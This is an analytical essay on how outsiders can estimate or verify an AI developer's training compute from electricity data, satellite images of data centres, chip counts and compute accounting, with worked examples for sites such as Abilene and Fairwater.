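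Growth in computation = growth in energy ÷ (change in energy per operation × change in PUE)

With the correct value of 0.6, the answer is 3. If the analyst assumes 0.5, it is 3.6. Both versions account for the whole increase in electricity:

| Factor | Effect if energy per operation is × 0.6 (TWh) | Effect if it is × 0.5 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | +1.454 | +1.695 |
| Energy per operation | −0.676 | −0.917 |
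| PUE | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Total | +0.710 | +0.710 |

An analyst can easily overestimate growth in computation by applying the new chips' specification to the whole installed base. Suppose the developer's new chips use half as much energy per operation as its old ones and do 80% of the second year's computation. Average energy per operation is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 of the earlier level. An analyst who used 0.5 instead would overestimate the growth in computation by 20%. Repeating the mistake for three years in a row would lead to an overestimate of 73%.

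To separate the effect of the chips themselves from the effect of the mix of generations, analysts can treat each generation as its own category, apply the formula to each and add the results. But a new generation does no computation in its first year, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Analysts either replace the zero with a very small positive number or use the formula's mathematical limit.

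PUE causes less trouble because it cannot fall below 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.145, removing all the overhead would cut electricity use by only 13%.

### The problem of circularity

The step that inferred computation was a single division and did not need LMDI. LMDI divides the change in energy among the factors only after the analyst has a value for each one. The algebra guarantees an exact result, so the correct and incorrect assumptions both fit perfectly. Benatia and colleagues likewise say of their own results that exact accounting does not make the inputs certain, and that the intensity term does not show why intensity changed.

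Electricity use equals the number of operations multiplied by the energy used per operation. An analyst can therefore calculate growth in computation from electricity data only if someone has measured energy per operation independently, for example by recording the power and output of the same type of server on a similar workload. If the analyst instead assumes that efficiency followed its usual trend, the estimate depends on that assumption as much as on the electricity data.

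In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) model the electricity used by AI in the United States as the number of FLOP multiplied by the energy per FLOP, including cooling and other overheads. For 2023, they derived a value of 3.85 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP from the literature. The resulting electricity estimate was lower than observed statistics, so they doubled this value.

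Doubling the amount of computation would have matched the statistics equally well, so the electricity data could not show which term was wrong, or whether both were. The adjusted value is also about 19 times the energy per operation in the earlier calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. Part of the gap may arise because the value draws on literature that includes a study of supercomputers, which are usually rated on 64-bit arithmetic. This matters little to Kim and colleagues, who are exploring how electricity demand could develop under different assumptions, but it would matter a great deal to someone who used the model's FLOP to estimate how much computation AI companies had done.

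Decomposition is more informative with a separate measure of activity. Benatia and colleagues found that energy use per person in Louisiana changed little between 2006 and 2022 because a sharp fall in activity, mainly industrial, offset a strong rise in industrial energy intensity. They could detect this because they had data on industrial output as well as energy.

A developer's compute reports could be used in a similar way. Suppose the developer in the example reported that its computation had grown only 1.5-fold while its electricity use grew 1.71-fold. With PUE at 0.95 times its earlier level, energy per operation would have had to rise by 20%, which would be odd at a company that had just installed more efficient chips. Under-reporting could explain the rise, but so could a lower MFU, or growth in experiments and inference that the compute reports did not cover. A checker can calculate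 the efficiency figure from the developer's report and the electricity data, then compare it with what is known about the chips, so the comparison is not circular.

### Choosing what to count

The result also depends on the measure of activity. Counting compute instances suited a study of general-purpose data centres, but it measures the number of virtual machines rather than the work done on them. An instance in 2018 may have done far more arithmetic than one in 2010, so a 6.5-fold rise in instances need not mean a 6.5-fold rise in computation.

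Tokens seem a more natural unit for language models, and companies can count them easily, but most model families divide text into tokens in their own way, as *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM* (2025) points out. The energy used per token also varies greatly. In tests of AI agents that write software, *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) found that a token the model produced took 30 to 1,000 times as much energy as one it read. The system that processed the fewest tokens in total used the most energy. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on scientific work, warns that token counts do not reveal the FLOP performed inside a model.

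Measuring efficiency by tasks completed comes closest to what users care about. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, by Spencer, Singh and colleagues (2026), finds that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Data centres' total electricity use still rose, reaching 485 TWh worldwide in 2025, and AI-focused data centres used 50% more than the year before.

If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, using 50% more electricity at a tenth of the energy per task would mean running fifteen times as many tasks. But major model providers reported only threefold growth in active users and fivefold growth in revenue over the past year. Spencer and colleagues explain that people are also using AI for more demanding work. Generating video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. The researchers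 therefore treat efficiency, the number of users and the mix of uses as separate influences on demand.

These figures fit into a three-factor identity, with each task measured as a number of simple queries:

Energy = users × simple-query equivalents per user × energy per simple query

For 2025, that gives 1.5 = 3 × 5 × 0.1. The fivefold rise is calculated from the other three numbers rather than measured, and it includes the electricity that companies used for training, which has no direct connection to the number of users.

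Estimates of the sector's electricity use built up from queries have the same problem. Spencer and colleagues calculate that 10 billion queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of the 2025 total. The rest must go to other work, including training, video, agents and ordinary cloud services. No company that publishes its energy use per query has published a comparable breakdown of its planned capacity by use.

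Energy per task is a poor guide to energy per operation. Google reported a 33-fold reduction in energy per text prompt over the 12 months to May 2025, but the performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by only 30–40% a year over the past decade. At that rate, better chips would explain a factor of about 1.4. The remaining factor of about 24 would have to come from other changes, such as smaller models that need fewer operations per prompt and servers that handle more prompts at once. An analyst who used the 33-fold figure as a measure of chip efficiency would greatly overestimate how much computation a given amount of electricity supports.

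More efficient training raises a similar difficulty. Spencer and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. If activity were measured by the number of models trained to a given standard, it could grow while the number of operations stayed the same. To check a compute report, activity has to be measured in FLOP, because both the report and the legal thresholds use that unit.

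The 50% rise in electricity use at AI-focused data centres would imply that computation roughly doubled in 2025, if efficiency across all the chips in use improved by 30–40% and PUE and MFU stayed the same. If efficiency instead improved by 70%, as in Wu and Brocklehurst's trend, computation would have grown 2.55-fold. But because the IEA's model starts from server shipments, estimating computation from its electricity figures would use the shipment data indirectly and add an extra assumption about efficiency.

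## The case for estimating a developer's compute from its data centres

The most ambitious of the three positions is that an outsider can estimate a developer's training compute from its data centres. Its first premise is that the sites are conspicuous. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. It needs large transmission lines, and even public satellite images show such lines at aluminium smelters and desalination plants that use similar amounts of power. Construction also leaves records, because companies must obtain permits and arrange a power supply.

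The argument's other premise is that power limits the number of chips. Chips cannot run without power and cooling, and operators have little reason to pay for much more of either than their chips need. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of IT capacity costs $38 billion to build, including $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. A company that left a quarter of the land, buildings and utility works unused would waste about $3 billion per gigawatt, and one that could not power a quarter of its chips would waste even more. If this reasoning holds, power capacity is a good guide to the number of chips, and the hardware-based method can convert that number into an estimate of training compute.

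### What the main studies set out to verify

Two projects supply most of the evidence, and neither tries to check a reported figure for training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presents a public database that uses satellite images and permits to "independently verify capacity and construction progress". Capacity means the power a site can supply and the chips it can hold. The database started with 13 American sites and now covers 96 sites, which together have 15.1 GW of IT power and, by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity.

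The other project, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, is a study by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group. It recommends satellite images as one of several tools for verifying future AI agreements. It describes them as useful for confirming construction milestones and visible equipment, "rather than for measuring compute or internal activities". Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two projects are not fully independent.

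The FAS study shows outsiders catching companies in inaccurate statements. Khazna, a data-centre company, announced in October 2024 that it was building a 100 MW AI site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days before the second announcement shows unfinished foundations, and later images show the steel nearing completion only in August. The author acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

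The second case is Colossus, a site that the AI developer xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines there. According to FAS, xAI had permission for 15 at the time. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

A check on a compute report would also compare a company's statement with physical evidence. However, analysts can count turbines directly in an image, while for chips they can see only the supporting equipment. AI computing researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. FAS accepts that satellites cannot see chips, but replies that images can still support broad estimates of a site's capacity. The first position depends on how good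 those estimates are.

### Finding a site and reading its equipment

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. Its analysts then look for the buildings in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. When images are not enough, they search permits and other documents for an address.

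Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators along the building, and a substation connecting the site to the grid. These features are less helpful for telling an AI data centre from an ordinary one, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says is unlikely to be possible from satellite images. FAS also doubts that analysts could find large sites without already knowing roughly where to look. The method is therefore better suited to measuring known sites than to finding secret ones.

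Permits give a first estimate of a site's power. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so operators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough generators to carry the whole site at its peak, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, although plans change and many local governments do not put the documents online.

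Substations give a second estimate. At Colossus, the local utility published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation. FAS inferred that another substation of roughly the same size could supply about 150 MW, which matches the extra power the utility said xAI had requested.

The third estimate comes from cooling. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a site must be able to remove about as much heat as its IT equipment produces. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and, in images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, count the fans on each unit. This approach does not work for some designs. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

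### From cooling units to IT power

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that visible features predict how much heat a unit can remove. For air-cooled chillers, which blow outside air over coils, the main feature is the number of fans. Cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water, have a separate model. Two formulas then give the site's power:

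IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

A data centre has to remove heat from its power supplies and lighting as well as its IT equipment, so its total cooling capacity should fall between its IT power and its total facility power.

The first step can be tested at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch AI's model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to 211.7 MW under standard industry conversions. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

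The next step, inferring IT power from the size of the cooling towers, is less convincing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building an IT power of 79 MW. With the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI normally uses for Google, the formulas imply a cooling capacity of between 79 and 95 MW, less than half of what the towers can provide. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for denser chips. The permit confirms that analysts can judge the size of a cooling tower from above, but not that they can infer IT power from it.

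### From IT power to chips

If a company has disclosed how many chips a site holds, Epoch AI uses that number. Otherwise it infers the most likely chip from its estimates of which companies bought which chips, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. Three more formulas complete the method:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

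Performance = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip

H100-equivalents = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The server overhead allows for the rest of the server, and the IT overhead for network switches and other shared equipment.

A site with 100 MW of IT power can hold about 47,900 B200 chips if it is filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of them. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, lists the chip's rated power in this rack as 1,200 watts. Epoch AI puts the two overheads for the rack at a combined factor of 1.74, so each chip accounts for 2,088 watts of IT power.

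Nvidia's data sheet lists a peak rate of 720 petaFLOP/s for the rack with 8-bit numbers, or 10 petaFLOP/s (10^16 FLOP/s) per chip. That figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity. Halving the figure gives 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the rate SemiAnalysis lists without sparsity. At that rate, the site's performance is 2.39 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 121,000 H100-equivalents.

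The product's name can also cause errors. One "GB200" is a module with two B200 chips, and Nvidia lists the module's performance alongside the rack's. According to Epoch AI, industry sources that mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 chips. An analyst who counted them as modules would double the estimate.

The same calculation can start from the power of the whole rack, which Nvidia gives as 125 kilowatts. It can also be done for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72, a 136-kilowatt rack with the same number of chips, 72. Nvidia's data sheet for this rack gives the 8-bit training rate without sparsity, 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, so halving that figure would understate the rate.

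| Chip and starting point | IT power per chip (watts) | Chips in 100 MW | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, from chip power | 2,088 | 47,900 | 121,000 |
| B200, from rack power | 1,979 | 50,500 | 128,000 |
| Rubin, from rack power | 2,153 | 46,400 | 411,000 |

The two starting points for the B200 differ by about 5%. Changing the chip makes a much larger difference, more than tripling the site's computing capacity while hardly changing the number of chips. An analyst therefore needs to know which chips the company installed. Satellite images cannot show this, because the two racks draw such similar amounts of power that the cooling equipment would look much the same.

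A developer that used all the B200s for 90 days at 40% of their peak rate could perform about 7.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is several times the training compute of a recent frontier model, so a site of this size matters to anyone checking a leading developer.

At the same efficiency, about 640 B200s could reach the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, using only 1.3 MW of IT power. FAS concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones can occupy ordinary commercial buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, points out that an outsider looking for small sites by their steady power use would also have to rule out large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses. The first position can therefore apply to the developers with the largest sites, but not to every developer that might cross a threshold.

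### How the estimates compare with other evidence

Epoch AI's manufacturer data suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI's estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other reference value, the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of it. A further analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

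These results are encouraging but weaker than they look, partly because only two cases are confirmed. Omaha also shows that a correct estimate of cooling capacity can still lead to a wrong estimate of IT power. Some of the other reference values are estimates too, such as IT power calculated from a reported number of chips. Epoch AI also adjusted the model to fit the reference data after finding larger errors at first. The range of 77% to 118% therefore describes the model's fit to cases used to adjust it, and its errors at new sites could be larger.

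A proper test would use sites that were not used to build the model, with predictions fixed before the true figures came out. Until someone does this, the factor of 1.4 is the more useful guide because it allows for larger errors. For the 100 MW site with B200s, it gives a range of about 86,000 to 169,000 H100-equivalents, and one estimate in five would be off by more than a factor of 1.4. A developer could under-report its compute by a quarter and the reported figure would still fall within that range, even if the checker knew the type of chip, the MFU and the share of the site used for training.

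#### Abilene

The best-documented example is the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. Epoch AI had six sources for the site's power capacity, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. The estimates of total facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, with the highest 37% above the lowest, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most reliable. Such close agreement between different kinds of evidence is the strongest support for estimating compute from data centres, because an error in a permit is unlikely to match an error in counting fans.

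Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each building at 103 MW and its capacity at 127,000 H100-equivalents, close to the result of the 100 MW example. In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a total of 618 MW, or 103 MW each. But Crusoe, the company building the site, had already reported the same figure, so Oracle's statement confirms Crusoe's number rather than an estimate from satellite images.

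Company statements also improved the timeline. The third and fourth buildings at Abilene looked complete from above in late March 2026. In late April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was in operation at the site, which is the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI now estimates that the third and fourth began operating in May. An outsider who relied on the March image alone would have counted twice as much working hardware as the site had.

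This weakens the claim that the method is independent of the companies. Abilene has the most evidence of any site partly because Oracle, OpenAI and Crusoe have disclosed so much about it. A developer wanting to conceal its training compute could disclose less, and the checker would have to rely more on the cooling model.

#### Wisconsin

Misidentifying one type of equipment can make an estimate badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Their model then gave a power of 1.5 GW, which was so unrealistic for a building of that size that they caught the mistake. They might not have noticed a smaller error.

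Later estimates for the site have also changed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) put each building at around a gigawatt, but warned that its figures for this site were more speculative than usual. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* put the first building's IT power at 369 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the building would draw about 440 to 520 MW in total, roughly half the earlier estimate.

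The 2026 estimate includes a figure of 446,000 H100-equivalents, the same number the B200 calculation gives for 369 MW. This match does not support the power estimate, because the chip count was derived from that estimate.

SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells monitoring data, lists a much lower capacity of 114 MW for the site's first facility. The two companies may be counting different things, but a difference of more than threefold would make any estimate of training compute at the site very uncertain.

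FAS reports that Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Colossus at about 200 to 500 MW. This range includes the published capacity of 300 MW, but it is too wide to show whether a developer had reported only half its compute.

For a developer that uses several sites, some errors would cancel out. If an analyst overestimates one site's cooling and underestimates another's, the total may be more accurate than either estimate. A wrong assumption about the type of chip or the overheads would skew the estimates for many sites in the same direction, so adding sites would not remove the error. The analyst also needs to know which developer uses each site, and cloud companies often keep those arrangements secret.

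### Capacity and consumption

A data centre's nameplate capacity is the IT load it is designed to serve. Sarah Smith, who led the Berkeley researchers' 2026 update, warned in a January 2025 presentation for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that this capacity may not match the centre's peak load or any figure that an analyst can convert into electricity consumption.

Nameplate capacity is different from interconnection capacity, the maximum power that a data centre requests from the grid. Smith and colleagues report that data centres use only about half of their interconnection capacity on average, largely because they keep spare capacity for failures and maintenance. They describe this figure as poorly documented. At 50%, a site with a 100 MW grid connection would use 108,000 MWh in 90 days, half of what an analyst would calculate by assuming constant full power.

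In Nvidia's illustration of an AI data centre with 100 MW of grid power, cooling and other facility needs take 20 MW and losses in the racks take 10 MW. Failures, restarts and pauses to save a model's progress make another 10 MW unavailable for AI work, leaving 60 MW.

Smith's objection rules out treating capacity as energy use, but a defender of the first position can reply that the method uses capacity only to estimate the number of chips. That number then goes into the hardware-based method. The analyst still has to exclude idle chips, but can do so by adjusting the running time, without knowing how much electricity the site used.

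The reply works only if capacity is a reliable guide to the number of chips, and it may not be. A building may have its full power and cooling before it has all its chips, as may have happened at Abilene in March 2026. An operator may also install more chips than the building could power at their full rating, because the chips rarely all draw their maximum power at once.

Nvidia now sells software for this purpose. In Nvidia's inference tests, the software cut the power set aside for each GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts without reducing the work done, so 39% more racks could fit into the same power budget. On that basis, the 100 MW site could hold about 177,000 H100-equivalents instead of 128,000. Nvidia expects racks to draw more power in training than in inference, so a site that mostly trains models would gain less. An analyst who assumes rated power could still underestimate the hardware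 at a site that uses such software.

Heat offers some evidence of how heavily a site is being used. In August 2026, two months after Microsoft announced that the first Fairwater facility was fully operational, SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over it. Only parts of one building's cooling equipment were warm, which SynMax interpreted as partial or rising load. The neighbouring building gave no strong signal because its cooling units are on its sides. FAS suggests using thermal satellites as well. The sharpest commercial one can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across.

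A thermal image captures only a single moment of a training run that lasts for months. The utility's meter readings cover the whole run, but outsiders can use them only if the utility cooperates. *How to Catch a GPU* identifies this need for cooperation as a limit on power monitoring when the parties are adversaries.

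## The case for using electricity only as a ceiling on compute

A more cautious position is that a developer's electricity and chips set only an upper limit on how much it computed. Like the first position, this one has to be pieced together, in this case from research on verifying compliance with AI treaties and export rules.

The position rests on a distinction in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes audits of cloud providers. Compute is the work a customer has done over a period, while computational power is the capacity available to the customer at a given moment. Chip counts and megawatts are evidence of capacity. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that there is no simple way to get from capacity to compute. A chip's utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its peak, depending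 on the work, the hardware and the software. Even with measurements of a chip's power draw, a checker might only be able to give two figures for the operations it did, one if it was training and another if it was running inference.

### An upper limit needs less information

An analyst can calculate a ceiling by setting each uncertain term to the value that allows the most computation, even if its true value is unknown. The analyst sets PUE and the share of the site used for the run, which outsiders seldom know, to 1, and MFU to the top of its plausible range. If the result is still below the reported figure, better information about those terms cannot make the two consistent.

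Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s used 40,000 MWh in 100 days. With a PUE of 1.145, an MFU of 40% and a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, that electricity would be enough for about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With a PUE of 1, an MFU of 60% and servers that draw only 80% of their rated power, it would be enough for 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But 10,000 chips running at 60% of their peak for 100 days can do only 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The ceiling is the lower of these last two figures, so in this case it is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP and is set by the number of chips.

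A safe ceiling can be well above the likely amount of computation. If the developer might have trained with 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak rate is twice as high, both limits double. The ceiling, still set by the chips, rises to about 10^26 FLOP, roughly three times the first estimate of 3.5 × 10^25.

A ceiling on compute can still show that some developers could not have reached a regulatory threshold. At an MFU of 60% with 16-bit numbers, a developer would need about 1,900 H100s to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A developer with 500 could not reach it within that time even with 8-bit numbers, so a regulator could accept its report of a lower figure without knowing anything about its models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends a similar first step for treaties, which is to exclude computing facilities incapable of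 a large training run. It adds that this is getting harder because developers are learning to train one model across several sites.

### High reports and low reports

For developers with enough chips to cross the threshold, the ceiling works in only one direction. Suppose the developer with 10,000 H100s used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model, and the checker knows only that the ceiling is 5.2 × 10^25:

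| Reported training compute (FLOP) | Is the report accurate? | Is it consistent with the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 | No, too high | No |
| 4 × 10^25 | No, too high | Yes |
| 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 × 10^24 | No, too low | Yes |

The ceiling rules out only the first report. The last report understates the training compute by more than half and puts the model below the EU's threshold, but it is consistent with the ceiling because the rest of the capacity could have been used for experiments, other models or users' requests.

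The same reasoning cannot produce a useful lower limit, because the analyst would have to choose the values that allow the least computation, and the smallest possible share of the site used for training is zero.

This is a serious weakness for a regulator. A ceiling would catch a developer that exaggerated its compute to impress investors, but a developer near a legal threshold has an incentive to report too little. Existing rules offer no other technical check. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's AI Act and a US executive order revoked in 2025 both relied on self-reported figures from developers.

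Ansari considers power monitoring a coarse proxy because, on its own, it cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found, using simulated data, that training has a recognisable power pattern, so more detailed readings can help. But detecting training at a site does not show how many operations the training took. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a separate study by the same researchers, concludes that power measurements alone constrain compute only weakly if an operator is trying to conceal some of it.

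### Compute accounting

A report that understates training compute can pass the electricity check because other work might explain the remaining capacity, so a checker can ask the developer to show what that work was. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier confirms the entries, for example by re-running samples of the work. The verifier then subtracts the confirmed uses from the total potential use and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a prohibited training run.

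*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the same procedure as a way for a developer to prove that it has not trained a model above some number of FLOP. Baker and colleagues, who worked out the method in the most detail, prefer to account for chips rather than electricity. AI chips have fewer uses than electricity, so a verifier who tracks chips has less need to examine unrelated activities.

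One of their formulas converts a declared training run into chip time:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × MFU)

The 10,000 H100s provide 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. At an MFU of 40%, each chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations. Suppose the developer reports a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and declares two other uses, and the verifier confirms all three:

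| Use | Chip-hours (million) | Equivalent at 40% MFU (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported training run | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Answering users' requests | 11.0 | 15.8 |
| Experiments | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Remainder | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Total | 24.0 | 34.6 |

The remainder could account for 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold. This would be a good result for a treaty that banned training runs above 10^25 FLOP, because the remainder is too small for a second run of that size.

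A compute report needs a stricter test, and the accounts must be more complete the closer the reported figure is to the threshold. The developer's figure is only 2 × 10^24 below it, so if the remainder also went into the reported model, the true total would be 1.15 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. To rule this out, the developer would have to account for more than 94% of its chip time, leaving a remainder of less than 1.4 million chip-hours.

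Some of the remainder will usually be idle time caused by failures, restarts and maintenance, and electricity readings can help confirm this. If a working server draws 80% of its rated power and an idle one 20%, the site's servers would use nearly 8% less electricity with those 2.4 million chip-hours idle than with every chip busy. A checker could detect that difference only if the margin of error in the servers' power draw were small enough.

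The result also depends on the assumed MFU. Baker and colleagues recommend a high estimate, so that the verifier doesn't attribute more chip time to a run than it needed. At 50% MFU, the reported run accounts for only 4.4 million chip-hours. The remainder grows to 3.6 million chip-hours, which could perform 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP at the same MFU.

But a high MFU estimate can be unfair to an honest developer. If the run really achieved 40% MFU, the developer used 1.1 million more chip-hours on it than the formula counts. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the best MFU achievable in practice, rather than a large overestimate, and giving developers technical help to reach it.

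### Repeated operations

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges another difficulty with its proposal. An honest developer that declares 10^25 FLOP may have executed 1.5 × 10^25 operations, because some calculations are repeated. A verifier who estimates the total from hardware activity would then find 5 × 10^24 more operations than the developer declared.

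The verifier could make an allowance for repetition. In another of Baker and colleagues' formulas, the declared operations are multiplied by a ratio:

Executed operations accounted for = declared operations × (executed operations ÷ operations the model needs)

A ratio of 1.5 would close the gap for that run. But if the verifier applied the same ratio to a run that repeated nothing, it would allow for operations that never took place. For the reported run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the excess would be 4 × 10^24, twice the run's distance from the EU's threshold. The most cautious choice is a ratio of 1, which allows for no repetition. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could instead cap the ratio, and they note that banning repetition entirely would make training substantially less efficient.

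Counting chip-hours instead of operations does not avoid the problem, because repeated calculations take up chip time. If a chip executes operations at 60% of its peak rate and a third of those operations are repeats, its MFU is 40%. A verifier who can see only that the chip is busy still has to find out how much of its work was necessary to train the model.

Limiting the connections between chips could let a verifier rule out their use in a large training run, however efficiently they worked. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data quickly, while a much smaller group can answer text requests with only a slow connection to other chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes dividing some chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups.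 The drawbacks are that such limits could prevent legitimate uses involving images or video, and that new training methods might need less communication.

### Completeness and correctness

All of this assumes that the inspector knows about every chip. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) distinguishes completeness (whether the inspector has accounted for all the chips that could train a model) from correctness (whether the known chips are doing what their owner declared).

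In the example, correctness depends on how the 24 million chip-hours are divided among their uses, and completeness depends on whether the developer has any chips beyond the 10,000. Another 1,000 H100s at a different site would add 2.4 million chip-hours and double the remainder, even if every entry for the first site was right.

Rented chips are an obvious gap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests having cloud providers calculate each customer's compute with the hardware-based method. Providers would need to share these figures to calculate the total for a customer that uses several of them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that when a developer buys services and cannot tell how much compute they involved, the cost is still clear and auditable. It recommends separate legal thresholds for cost and compute, so that each can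 back up the other.

Parshall examines whether an electricity grid can be used to find computing equipment that is missing from a register. Parshall's study covers only the register's completeness, on the assumption that separate inspections would deal with its correctness. Most of the study uses each site's average load and how steady that load is, because AI equipment runs around the clock while most businesses close at night. An appendix tests another technique, the energy balance, which subtracts the readings of all the meters downstream of a point from the reading at that point. The difference is the electricity lost in transmission plus whatever the downstream meters missed.

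This resembles compute accounting, but an unexplained remainder is stronger evidence of use on a grid than in a developer's accounts. Electricity that enters a network must either reach a load or be lost on the way, so an unexplained remainder shows that something used power. Computing capacity can go unused, so a remainder in a developer's accounts may be either undeclared work or idle capacity.

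Parshall tested the balance on data from the Caltech campus. The aim was to detect a load of 26 kilowatts, roughly what 16 H100s need with their servers and cooling. At an MFU of 40%, those chips could do about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 100 days, less than 1% of the EU's threshold. Parshall fitted the balance to one week of readings from March 2025 and applied it to the following week and a week in July. The remainder typically fluctuated by 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts, so a 26-kilowatt load switching on would stand out at five to seven times the usual fluctuation.

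The margin over unusual events was much smaller. About once a day, ordinary activity on the campus produced a jump of 19 to 24 kilowatts in the remainder, even when Parshall averaged the readings over one to two minutes. A single jump of 26 kilowatts would therefore be weak evidence of new computing equipment.

The balance also detects changes better than steady loads. Parshall had to subtract a constant of about 77 kilowatts, mostly for losses in transformers. Any equipment already running when monitoring began would be included in that constant and would become visible only when it stopped or restarted. No one has tried the method for this purpose on a utility's own lines, where hundreds or thousands of customer meters record only every 15 minutes or every hour, rather than every second as the Caltech meters did.

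A larger-scale precedent comes from British Columbia, where cannabis growers in the early 2010s were stealing about 850 GWh a year, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility BC Hydro used about 9,000 devices to compare readings from its lines and customer meters and estimate where the missing electricity was going. It eventually cut the annual losses by more than 80%. The utility used the readings to decide where to look, and an inspector searching for chips would likewise have to visit a site to learn what was using the power.

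## The case for relying on developers' own counts and records

A developer does not need to infer its training compute from electricity use, because it sets the size of the model, chooses the data and schedules the chips, and its software logs each training run. On the third view, a regulator should therefore define exactly which operations count, require developers to count them, and inspect the records when a figure looks doubtful. The case for this view draws on AI laws and official guidance about applying them, but neither was written to compare records with electricity data.

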